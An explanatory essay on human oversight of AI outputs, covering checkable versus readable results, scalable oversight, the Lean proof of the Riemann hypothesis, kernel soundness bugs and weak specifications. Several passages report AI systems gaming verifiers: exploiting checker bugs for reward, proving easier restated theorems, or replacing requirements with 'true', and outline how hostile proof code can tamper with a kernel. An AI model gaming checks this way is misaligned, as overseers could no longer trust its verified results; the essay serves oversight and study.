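# Human oversight of AI outputs that can be checked but not understood, or understood but not checked

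## Checking an output and understanding it are different things

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge an AI system's outputs well enough to accept, reject or correct them, and to train the system on those judgements. Oversight gets harder as AI systems take on more work, and more difficult work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three leading AI developers, say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. The proof is 17 million lines of code. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certify that it is correct and look forward to mathematicians explaining the ideas in it.

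In ordinary work, checking an answer and understanding it mostly happen together, but it is possible to check an answer without understanding it. Suppose an AI system reports that 8051 = 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying: 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3, which is 249, leaves 8051. This shows that the answer is right however the system found it, but the person who did the multiplication has learned nothing about how to factor the next number. The check doesn't require knowing why 8051 factors this way. The reason is that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always factors, here into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Someone who has followed that can see at once that 8091, which is 90² − 3², must be 87 × 93.

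Suppose the system forecasts that a country's electricity demand will double by 2040 because its population is growing, its drivers are switching to electric cars and its data centres are multiplying. Every step makes sense, and a reader can say which assumption would have to be wrong for the forecast to fail, but nobody can confirm the forecast today.

### Two definitions

An output is *checkable* when the overseer can practically carry out a procedure that accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones without trusting the system that produced them. For example, the overseer can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. Waiting until 2040 doesn't make a forecast for that year checkable, because whoever needs the forecast has to act before then. Asking the system whether it is sure doesn't count as a check either, because it relies on trusting the system.

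An output is *readable* when a competent person can follow it, say why it works and predict what follows from it. Prediction is included because people are poor judges of their own comprehension. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, cites research that found only a weak correlation between students' confidence that they had understood technical material and their measured understanding. A test is therefore better evidence than a feeling of having understood. Bodkin and colleagues propose one for AI laboratories, the "comprehension audit", in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent auditor without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. Somebody on the team must understand the design thoroughly, but nobody has to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry as a whole can explain.

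The two properties combine in four ways:

| | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | 8051 = 83 × 97, with the difference-of-squares explanation | A clearly argued forecast for 2040 |
| **Not readable** | A machine-checked proof 17 million lines long | A trained neural network, with the assurance that it will always do what its owners want |

The neural network in the last cell is a very large array of numbers set by a training process. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, say that designers do not write the network's behaviour into its code, and that nobody can yet read that behaviour off the code and the numbers. Checking the network is no easier than understanding it. Famous theorems in theoretical computer science show how a weak but trustworthy verifier can check the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover. Aaronson points out in *Theory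 and AI Alignment* that these theorems all require a mathematical formulation of the disputed statement, and "this AI will do what I want" has none. He suspects that finding one is most of the problem.

### Matters of degree

Few outputs fit neatly into one category. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. All three came as computer-checkable code. A result on the Euler equations of fluid flow also had a human-readable proof. The paper on the related Navier–Stokes equations was "technically human-readable" and had a clear general strategy, but someone still needed to write it up properly. The Riemann proof existed only as code.

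Whether an output can be checked depends on who is checking it and what resources they have. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to compare AI models on problems too hard for the human graders. It defines a verifier as an agent with a budget and a procedure that returns one of three verdicts on an alleged error: upheld, rejected or unresolved. By this definition, a mathematician with a free month is a different verifier from the same mathematician with a free afternoon. Both may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is valid throughout, though either could probably settle whether one step follows from the step before. An upheld error proves the answer wrong, but an answer may still be wrong even if nobody has found an error in it.

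Tools let a person do more with limited resources, as a calculator does for multiplication. But Marro and colleagues warn that a limit remains, because the person still has to understand how the tool behaves and whether its input is correct.

Many requests can be checked only in part. If someone asks for a polite refusal of under 100 words, a program can count the words but can't measure politeness. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) breaks such requests into checklists and has a language model score each item. Training on those scores raised results on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, by up to 11.1 points. However, partial credit can reward an incomplete answer.

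The two properties also depend on each other. Where the only available check is a person reading closely, an unreadable answer can't be checked. Marro and colleagues let a critic defeat an answer on that ground, by showing that a crucial step is missing or too vague to assess within the budget. *Ascertaining Learning* concludes that human supervisors need little competence where an easy check exists and full competence where none does, and it holds that AI is most useful precisely in the cases without one. Its examples of such cases include research-level argument. This conclusion now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics, because a computer can check a research-level proof that no supervisor could have written.

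### The claim, the argument and the system

People can check a claim, the argument for it, or the system that produced both. Multiplying 83 by 97 tests only the claim about their product. The Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many numbers and can't be tested directly in this way, so the computer checks the argument instead. The forecast can't be checked until 2040, and a plausible argument for it doesn't settle whether it is true. Until then, people can only check the system, by looking at its record on past forecasts, how its makers trained it, and perhaps what happens inside it as it works.

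Showing that a claim, the argument for it, or the system that produced it is good does not show that the other two are. A schoolchild who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes reaches a correct claim by an invalid argument. A system with a good record can still be wrong about a particular claim.

Arguments need particular care because an AI system can produce text that looks like an explanation but serves only to win approval. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes a coding agent that reconciles two conflicting versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. A reader cannot tell from the report alone whether it is true or just meant to head off questions. The report becomes testable once the agent adds a reason that could turn out to be false, such as that the older version still referred to a component that no longer exists. Lumbroso grades a reason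 as legible if a third party can read it, contestable if it comes with whatever would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can compare it with what the agent does. The grade depends on the reader. When Lumbroso had AI systems build a mobile application in a programming language he did not need to read, he could verify the reasons about the application's purpose, but the reasons about its code were only legible and contestable to him.

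### Proof assistants, kernels and specifications

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in a formal proof, somebody or something has checked every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. There are so many steps that this is a job for a computer. A *proof assistant* is software in which people or AI systems write proofs as code and the computer checks them step by step. Examples include Rocq and Lean. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*, who uses it mainly for Mathlib, its large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. Spelling out every step makes a proof longer. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one is called the "de Bruijn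 factor".

The *kernel* is the small core of a proof assistant that decides whether each step follows from the rules. Other parts of the software may help find or display a proof, but no proof counts until the kernel accepts it. People can therefore rely on a small program to check a proof, whoever wrote the proof. The kernel can still have bugs, so Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends exporting each proof and running it through several independent checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug. De Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, lists this kind of export among Lean's basic features.

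The *specification* is the exact formal statement of what a proof must establish or what a program must do, and a person still has to check it. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof that fills hundreds of pages. The kernel checks the proof, and a human confirms that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Miranda adds that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) makes a similar proposal for programs. Reviewers who cannot judge every change can still judge the decisions and contracts that tools check the changes against, because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes.

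### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to keep human supervision accurate when an AI system is more capable than its supervisors. The term goes back to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. According to Bodkin and colleagues, that paper was concerned with how to train AI well using a limited amount of human judgement. Later definitions emphasize the gap in ability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) discusses how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In one such protocol, *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

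Reviewers' attention is still scarce. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also know of no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### What can be checked decides what can be rewarded

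Oversight also shapes the next version of the system. In reinforcement learning, a system produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the system learns therefore depends on where the scores come from.

The rewards used to train a model can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters say which answers they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and score new answers. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program compares a final number with the known answer, runs tests on a piece of code, or passes a proof to a proof assistant.

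*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, prefers the program wherever a task allows one, because flattery cannot affect its result. A reward model only approximates human preferences, and the system in training can find where the approximation is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that with automatic checks, the only possible failure is an incorrect answer that passes, such as code that exploits weak tests. Many errors can still get through this way, because tests run code on only some inputs. Passing them therefore falls well short of checkability as defined above, though checking with a proof assistant comes much closer.

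A deeper weakness of ratings is that they measure acceptance. Lumbroso observes that a system that has learned what its supervisor will accept may have learned little about the task. Developers still need ratings, though. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, describes ratings and automatic rewards as complements, because automatic rewards exist only where someone can verify outputs objectively, and even there they usually capture a narrow notion of quality. Developers can reward a mathematical answer for being correct, but when the output is a business strategy or an argument that a system is safe, they mostly have to reward it for convincing someone. Training can then widen any gap between what is convincing and what is correct.

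### When approval counts as oversight

Much of today's "human oversight" only requires a person to click a button. Lumbroso notes that several coding agents ask people to approve or deny commands whose consequences they can't realistically work out in the time available. People can meet that requirement without understanding the commands at all.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless, which is too strong as a general rule. A person who multiplies 83 by 97 before approving the answer has exercised some oversight. On Miranda's account, so has a person who studies the formal statement of a theorem and leaves the kernel to check the proof. But approval may have to convey more than correctness. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if AI could verify its own outputs perfectly, high-stakes uses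 would still need a human who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. These writers disagree about what a person must be able to do for their approval to count as oversight, and the requirement may differ between a proof that nobody can read and a forecast that nobody can confirm.

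## How a computer certifies a proof that nobody has read

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day by running programs on it. Nobody read its 17 million lines in that time, so the value of the certificate depends on what those programs can detect.

### What happens when Lean accepts a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a *type* and a proof of it as an object of that type. Programmers use types to prevent mistakes such as giving a word to a function that expects a number, and Lean uses them to prevent bad inferences. A proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. If someone gives it a proof of something other than P, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the step. Checking a proof therefore means using a fixed set of rules to check that every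 part of a long expression has the right type.

People usually write *tactics*, short commands such as "simplify this", which Lean compiles into these full expressions, called *proof terms*. For example, Lean can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 from its definitions of numbers and addition. It builds the whole numbers from zero and a "successor" operation that adds one, so 2 is the successor of the successor of zero. Addition has two rules: adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the successor of *b* to *a* gives the successor of *a* + *b*. These rules turn 2 + 2 into the successor of the successor of 2, which is 4. Both sides of the equation are now the same expression, so the rule that anything equals itself completes the proof.

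The term does not have to include all of these steps. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* show that one tactic proves 2 + 2 = 4 with a tiny term and leaves the calculation to the kernel, while another tends to write long, explicit terms. A proof's length is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to check.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and most mathematics in Lean needs no more than three. Under the first, two statements that imply each other are equal. The second lets an author group objects that are alike in some respect and treat each group as a single object. The third, the axiom of choice, lets an author pick an element from any collection that has one. The list matters because an author can declare any statement an axiom, including the theorem to be proved.

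The list of axioms also shows gaps in a proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* gives a theorem that 2 equals 2, whose entire proof is the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a proof that nobody has written yet. Lean treats "sorry" as an axiom, so it appears in the list.

The list of axioms takes some care to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files on a website that AI models write. Between two releases of Lean, the list for one unchanged theorem grew from two axioms to three, because the newer release produced a different proof of a minor fact that the theorem used. The audit also found that Lean's command for checking a whole project lists every axiom used anywhere in the export, including in Lean's own basic library, so a person who wants to know what one theorem depends on has to ask about that theorem specifically.

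The last step is to compare what the code proves with what somebody wanted proved. A theorem's name doesn't guarantee what it states, since a file could redefine "prime number" and then prove something easy about "prime numbers". A tool called Comparator guards against this. Its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes a "challenge" file, which states the theorem, and a "solution" file, which claims to prove it. The user lists the permitted axioms and can add a second kernel to the check. If the challenge file uses only definitions from a trusted library, whoever writes the solution cannot change what the statement means.

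### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, drew up four questions to ask when someone says that a computer has checked a proof. He was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and the questions appear in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the others because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that a kernel catches. Some readers took the Lean code as conclusive, while others pointed out that Lean had recently had a serious bug and that AI systems sometimes cheat to earn a reward. Buzzard thinks the code is strong evidence once someone has run the right tests, but that nobody had yet run them for many of the papers.

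His first question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, which only a person can judge.

The next question is whether the code compiles. This can be hard to check when an AI system has written millions of lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Code can also stop compiling as Lean changes. Two of the 26 files in the Artificial Wasteland audit didn't compile under the newest release, and the instructions for one of them didn't say which release to use.

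The third and fourth questions, as quoted in Artificial Wasteland, are whether the code proves "the theorem as stated" and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Axiom lists and Comparator help answer the third, but the fourth requires checking the proof with other kernels.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the points where a particular function, the zeta function, equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the code counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no explanatory comments.

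Alpöge admitted in an accompanying note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also wrote that a prose version had run to more than 250,000 pages, and the figure spread around the world. Three days later he apologised and said the figure was a joke (Imperatrice, 2026, *« C'était une blague »*). He conceded that the code was full of rubbish, but he did not withdraw the proof.

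So on the day of its release, nobody, including the author, could vouch for the whole argument. People could still answer Buzzard's four questions, and the Lean and Mathlib communities organised their joint statement around those questions.

The proof uses the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted that statement, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof.

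Dozens of people compiled the code, and all got the same export file, which records the finished proof. Maier adds that a build without network access produced the same file, and that the archive's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte.

Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the theorem's statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports Rubinstein's own check, which found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the five is the Riemann hypothesis, and the others extend it to a wider family of functions.

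Several kernels accepted the proof. One was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust. In Rubinstein's run, nanoda checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the five results depend on and found no errors.

The accounts differ on whether Lean's official kernel had checked the complete export file by 21 November. The joint statement of that date lists it among the programs that had. Maier writes that on the morning of 22 November the official kernel had accepted every module of the code but was still checking the complete export. The kernel stage of the official Comparator run was also still going, and Buzzard was waiting for that result. The communities may therefore have announced full confidence slightly before the last check finished. The discrepancy matters little now, because a much shorter version with identical theorem statements passed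 Comparator and all its kernels on 26 November, according to Rubinstein.

### Proof files can contain hostile code

The joint statement stresses that the kernels worked on an "inert" export. This matters because a Lean file is a program as well as a proof. Its author can write custom tactics, which run on the reader's computer while the file compiles. They run in the same process as the kernel, so a hostile tactic could tamper with the kernel's memory.

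In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), a participant in the Lean community's forum warned that Lean's acceptance of a proof means little when the proof comes from someone the reader doesn't trust. They recommended an external checker but weren't sure that any existing one could handle Mathlib. At the time, the most realistic abuse seemed to be academic fraud. AI systems now write many proofs, and rewarding a system whenever the checker accepts can teach it to fool the checker if that is easier than finding a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, says he has so far seen AI agents try to exploit bugs in Lean only when someone asked them to, as publicity stunts.

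Such bugs do exist. Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model. It let a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel make the kernel accept any theorem, although, according to the notes, such a program already had more direct ways to do this. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports a flaw outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of a text. This flaw made Lean display blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

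The remedy is to export the finished proof as plain data and have a separate program check it. Nothing in the data runs, so hostile code in the original files can't affect the checker. Such code might still corrupt the export while Lean is writing it. But the export must still pass the kernels and match a statement that somebody else wrote, and if it does both, it is a proof regardless of how it was produced.

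### The soundness bug

Exporting doesn't help if the kernel itself is wrong. A kernel is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement, and in the summer of 2026 Lean's official kernel turned out to be unsound. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), published an account on 1 August, titled *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it, but the proof was invalid. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the kernel could be made to accept any statement.

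The bug lay in how the kernel handled certain definitions. In Lean, people often define a type by listing the ways to build its members, as with zero and successor for the whole numbers. Some definitions wrap another type around the one they are defining, as when a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates a helper type. The wrapping type can carry a parameter that its contents never mention. The kernel dropped that parameter when it generated the helper type, so it never checked what the author had put there. A nonsensical expression there could lead to a contradiction. Lean's normal front end would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass the front end and send the definition straight to the kernel.

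De Moura calls this a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. The developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. They later made the kernel check that such parameters behave as parameters, and added the exploit to a public test suite for kernels.

Comparator offered no protection by itself, according to Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026. A second kernel, nanoda, should have offered protection because it did check the position that the official kernel skipped. But Kumar's file also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, which still had an unrelated bug that the maintainers had only just fixed. The file's error was in an expression that the official kernel never inspected and the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

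Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson, who helped develop the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares storing whole proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He prefers a design from the 1970s that stores no proofs and makes each theorem a protected kind of data that only the rules of inference can create.

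Paulson's claim about the record soon needed qualifying. De Moura reports that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Paulson could reply that these errors were found by deliberate search, and that a second kernel has still not saved anyone from a false theorem they were relying on.

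De Moura has the better argument about design when the proof's author is untrusted. An attacker can alter a program's memory or write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to check the proof in a separate process, which requires the proof to be stored. Paulson's preferred design protects theorems only while nothing in the same process can bypass the programming language's rules.

Lean's release notes for September 2026 list three further soundness problems, which AI-driven testing had found and the developers had fixed. This shows that the kernel was less reliable than its users had supposed. But by the time the Riemann proof appeared in November, Lean's kernels had just been through several months of unusually thorough testing.

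### Who checks the checker?

All this seems to support the objection that certification only moves trust somewhere else. Mathematicians used to trust the colleagues who had read a proof, and now they trust a program. If a second program verifies the first, something has to verify the second as well.

The need for trust has moved to the kernel, a much smaller program that doesn't change with each new proof. Seventeen million lines of new code would need new readers, whereas the same kernel checks every proof in the language, so each search for bugs in it benefits all later users. Someone who doubts a kernel can also write another. Breitner counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that hosts and tests them. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), disagreements between two independent kernels reveal bugs that neither would catch alone.

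To get past several kernels, a false proof must exploit a bug in every one of them. If two kernels each have a 1% chance of containing a bug that a particular false proof could use, and the bugs are unrelated, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. But bugs are sometimes related. The kernel lean4lean contained the same bug as the official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had carried over that part of the design. Counting kernels can therefore overstate the number of independent checks. The six kernels that accepted the shortened Riemann proof amount to roughly three independent checks, because one is a variant of the official kernel, lean4lean follows the official kernel closely, and another is a translation of one of the others.

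Another answer is to prove that a checker is sound. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes two checkers with such proofs, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote both the program and the proof for con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof translates Lean into set theory, turning each type into a set and each object of that type into a member of the set. A false statement becomes the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the one in July and answers the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent. The extra assurance doesn't make checking slower. Con-leche checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using fewer instructions than the official kernel.

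A correct program can still misbehave if its compiler, the software that turns it into machine instructions, has a bug. To address this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking procedure. The two programs depend on different compilers, and de Moura thinks it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

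This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. If the official kernel has an undiscovered bug, that proof could be wrong. But a wrong proof about con-leche wouldn't by itself let a false theorem through. Con-leche would also have to contain a real bug, and the false theorem's proof would have to exploit that bug and pass the other kernels' checks too.

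A less familiar concern is who wrote the checkers. Claude helped find the Riemann proof and also wrote con-leche. If the same family of AI models writes both a proof and its checker, the same mistake may affect both, and a deceptive model would have an opportunity to mislead its users. The certificate is stronger because the official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof, and neither grew out of con-leche.

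### What people still have to trust

Any proof that ends the regress must assume something. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Mathematicians who accept conventional proofs already assume much the same, so they need to assume little more to accept this one.

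Users still have to trust compilers, processors and the software that handles very large numbers, all of which can contain errors. Running different kernels on different computers makes it unlikely that the same error affects every check. Users must also keep their checkers up to date, as the old copy of nanoda showed. Someone still has to check the formal statement, because no kernel can do that.

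For the Riemann hypothesis these risks are very small. Maier quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who has published records of many of the checks, as saying that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero". His judgement is reasonable, and it means the proof is more reliable than many that a few referees have read.

Most people can't repeat the checks themselves. Rubinstein used his university's computing servers, and even the shortened proof took Comparator five hours. He published his scripts so that others could rerun them, but readers without that kind of hardware have to trust those who did. Even fewer people may be able to run the checks as projects grow. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and he says that the current way of running external kernels won't scale to that size. The Lean developers are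 working on more compact exports and on checkers that re-examine only what has changed. Until those exist, an AI system could write a proof too large for anyone to put through several kernels, and people would again have to rely on one.

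## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what was meant, no matter how many kernels accept the proof. Miranda regards this division of labour as an opportunity, because checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." The reader has to keep only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions in mind, rather than every line of the proof.

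The same argument has been made for software. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes that a person write the specification while an AI system writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The person then runs a proof checker, which Tegmark says can be written in 300 lines of Python. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

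The argument works only if the specification is much shorter than the work it stands for, the reader understands it, it captures what the reader wanted, and nothing outside it matters. Fermat's Last Theorem comes close to this ideal. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write the 13-million-line proof, with its 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader can skip the proof, provided the short statement at the end is right.

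### What a mathematical statement rests on

Even a short statement can be wrong. On the Xena Project blog, Buzzard gives Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, because 0 + 0 = 0. It needed the condition that a, b and c are positive. The code still compiles, though a mathematician who knows Lean would notice the error.

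This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement without exploiting a bug. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove does more damage. Suppose the condition had been that n is at least 3 and at most 2. No number meets it, so the statement is trivially true and the kernel would accept a very short proof. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a question as an easier one and prove that instead, without showing the two are equivalent.

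The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is also unusual in needing only whole numbers, addition and powers, which Mathlib already defines. For more advanced mathematics, somebody has to write the definitions first. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

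So the specification is sometimes as long as a book, and a machine may have written it. There is still much less to read than everything the file imports, since 5,600 lines is about 2% of that. But somebody has to read those lines before anyone can say that a person has checked whether the specification says what was meant.

A reader also has to confirm that the formal theorem is the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalisations were complete. Still, a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean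 code could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

A correct main theorem doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which confirms that the theorem is true but not that the original proof is correct.

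Bastounis and colleagues found similar substitutions in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result, and its proof uses a different calculation. They don't say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, but the proof the kernel checked is not the one people read. This happens because the AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the translation with the original. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) observe in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that the difference matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a great deal to an author who wants to know whether their own derivation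 holds.

### Specifying a program that sorts a list

In software the gap between the statement and the intention is usually wider. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that its output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no items out of order. The verifier checks the program only against the specification, so it certifies the program.

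To fix this, the specification must also require each item to appear as many times in the output as in the input. If it required only that every item in one list appear somewhere in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With the stricter requirement, exactly one output satisfies the specification for any given list of numbers.

That still leaves out much of what the user wants. A program could try every possible ordering until it reached the sorted one. Twenty different items have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, so at a billion orderings per second the search could take 77 years. Another program could sort the list quickly but also send a copy to a stranger. Few people would think to forbid this when asking a colleague for a sorting program.

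*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a specification *sound* if everything it allows is something the user intended, and *complete* if it allows everything the user intended. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" is complete, since it allows every correctly sorted list, but unsound, since it also allows an empty list whatever the input. People tend to notice an incomplete specification because correct programs fail to meet it. An unsound one is harder to notice, because wrong programs can pass and the user sees only a successful verification. No program can test for these properties automatically, because only the user knows what the user intended.

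### When AI writes the program or the specification

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to Tegmark's proposal. AI models were given a formal specification and asked to write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. At least one of nine models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean. The models tested were from 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

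The researchers read a random sample of the successes and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. About a quarter of the verified programs therefore solved a different problem from the intended one. Better models won't necessarily fix this. The researchers also had to guard against models replacing a requirement with "true", which every program satisfies.

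The results are worse when nobody supplies a specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing system that answers programming requests by writing Dafny code, verifying it and converting it to Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the answers, but only 5.3% of the accepted answers contained any requirement on what the program should return. For the rest, Dafny had proved properties such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing general about whether its answer is right. Just 1.9% referred to a requirement in a separate specification, though this stricter test also fails some answers with sensible requirements of their own.

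The mistake is to read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% correct". Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the system's designers, whose example prompt included no such requirement. They also built a system that requires a link to a specification, and 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed tests withheld from the system. A requirement with a reassuring name can be very weak. In one of their illustrations, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the requirement "MaxCorrect" is only that the result be at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

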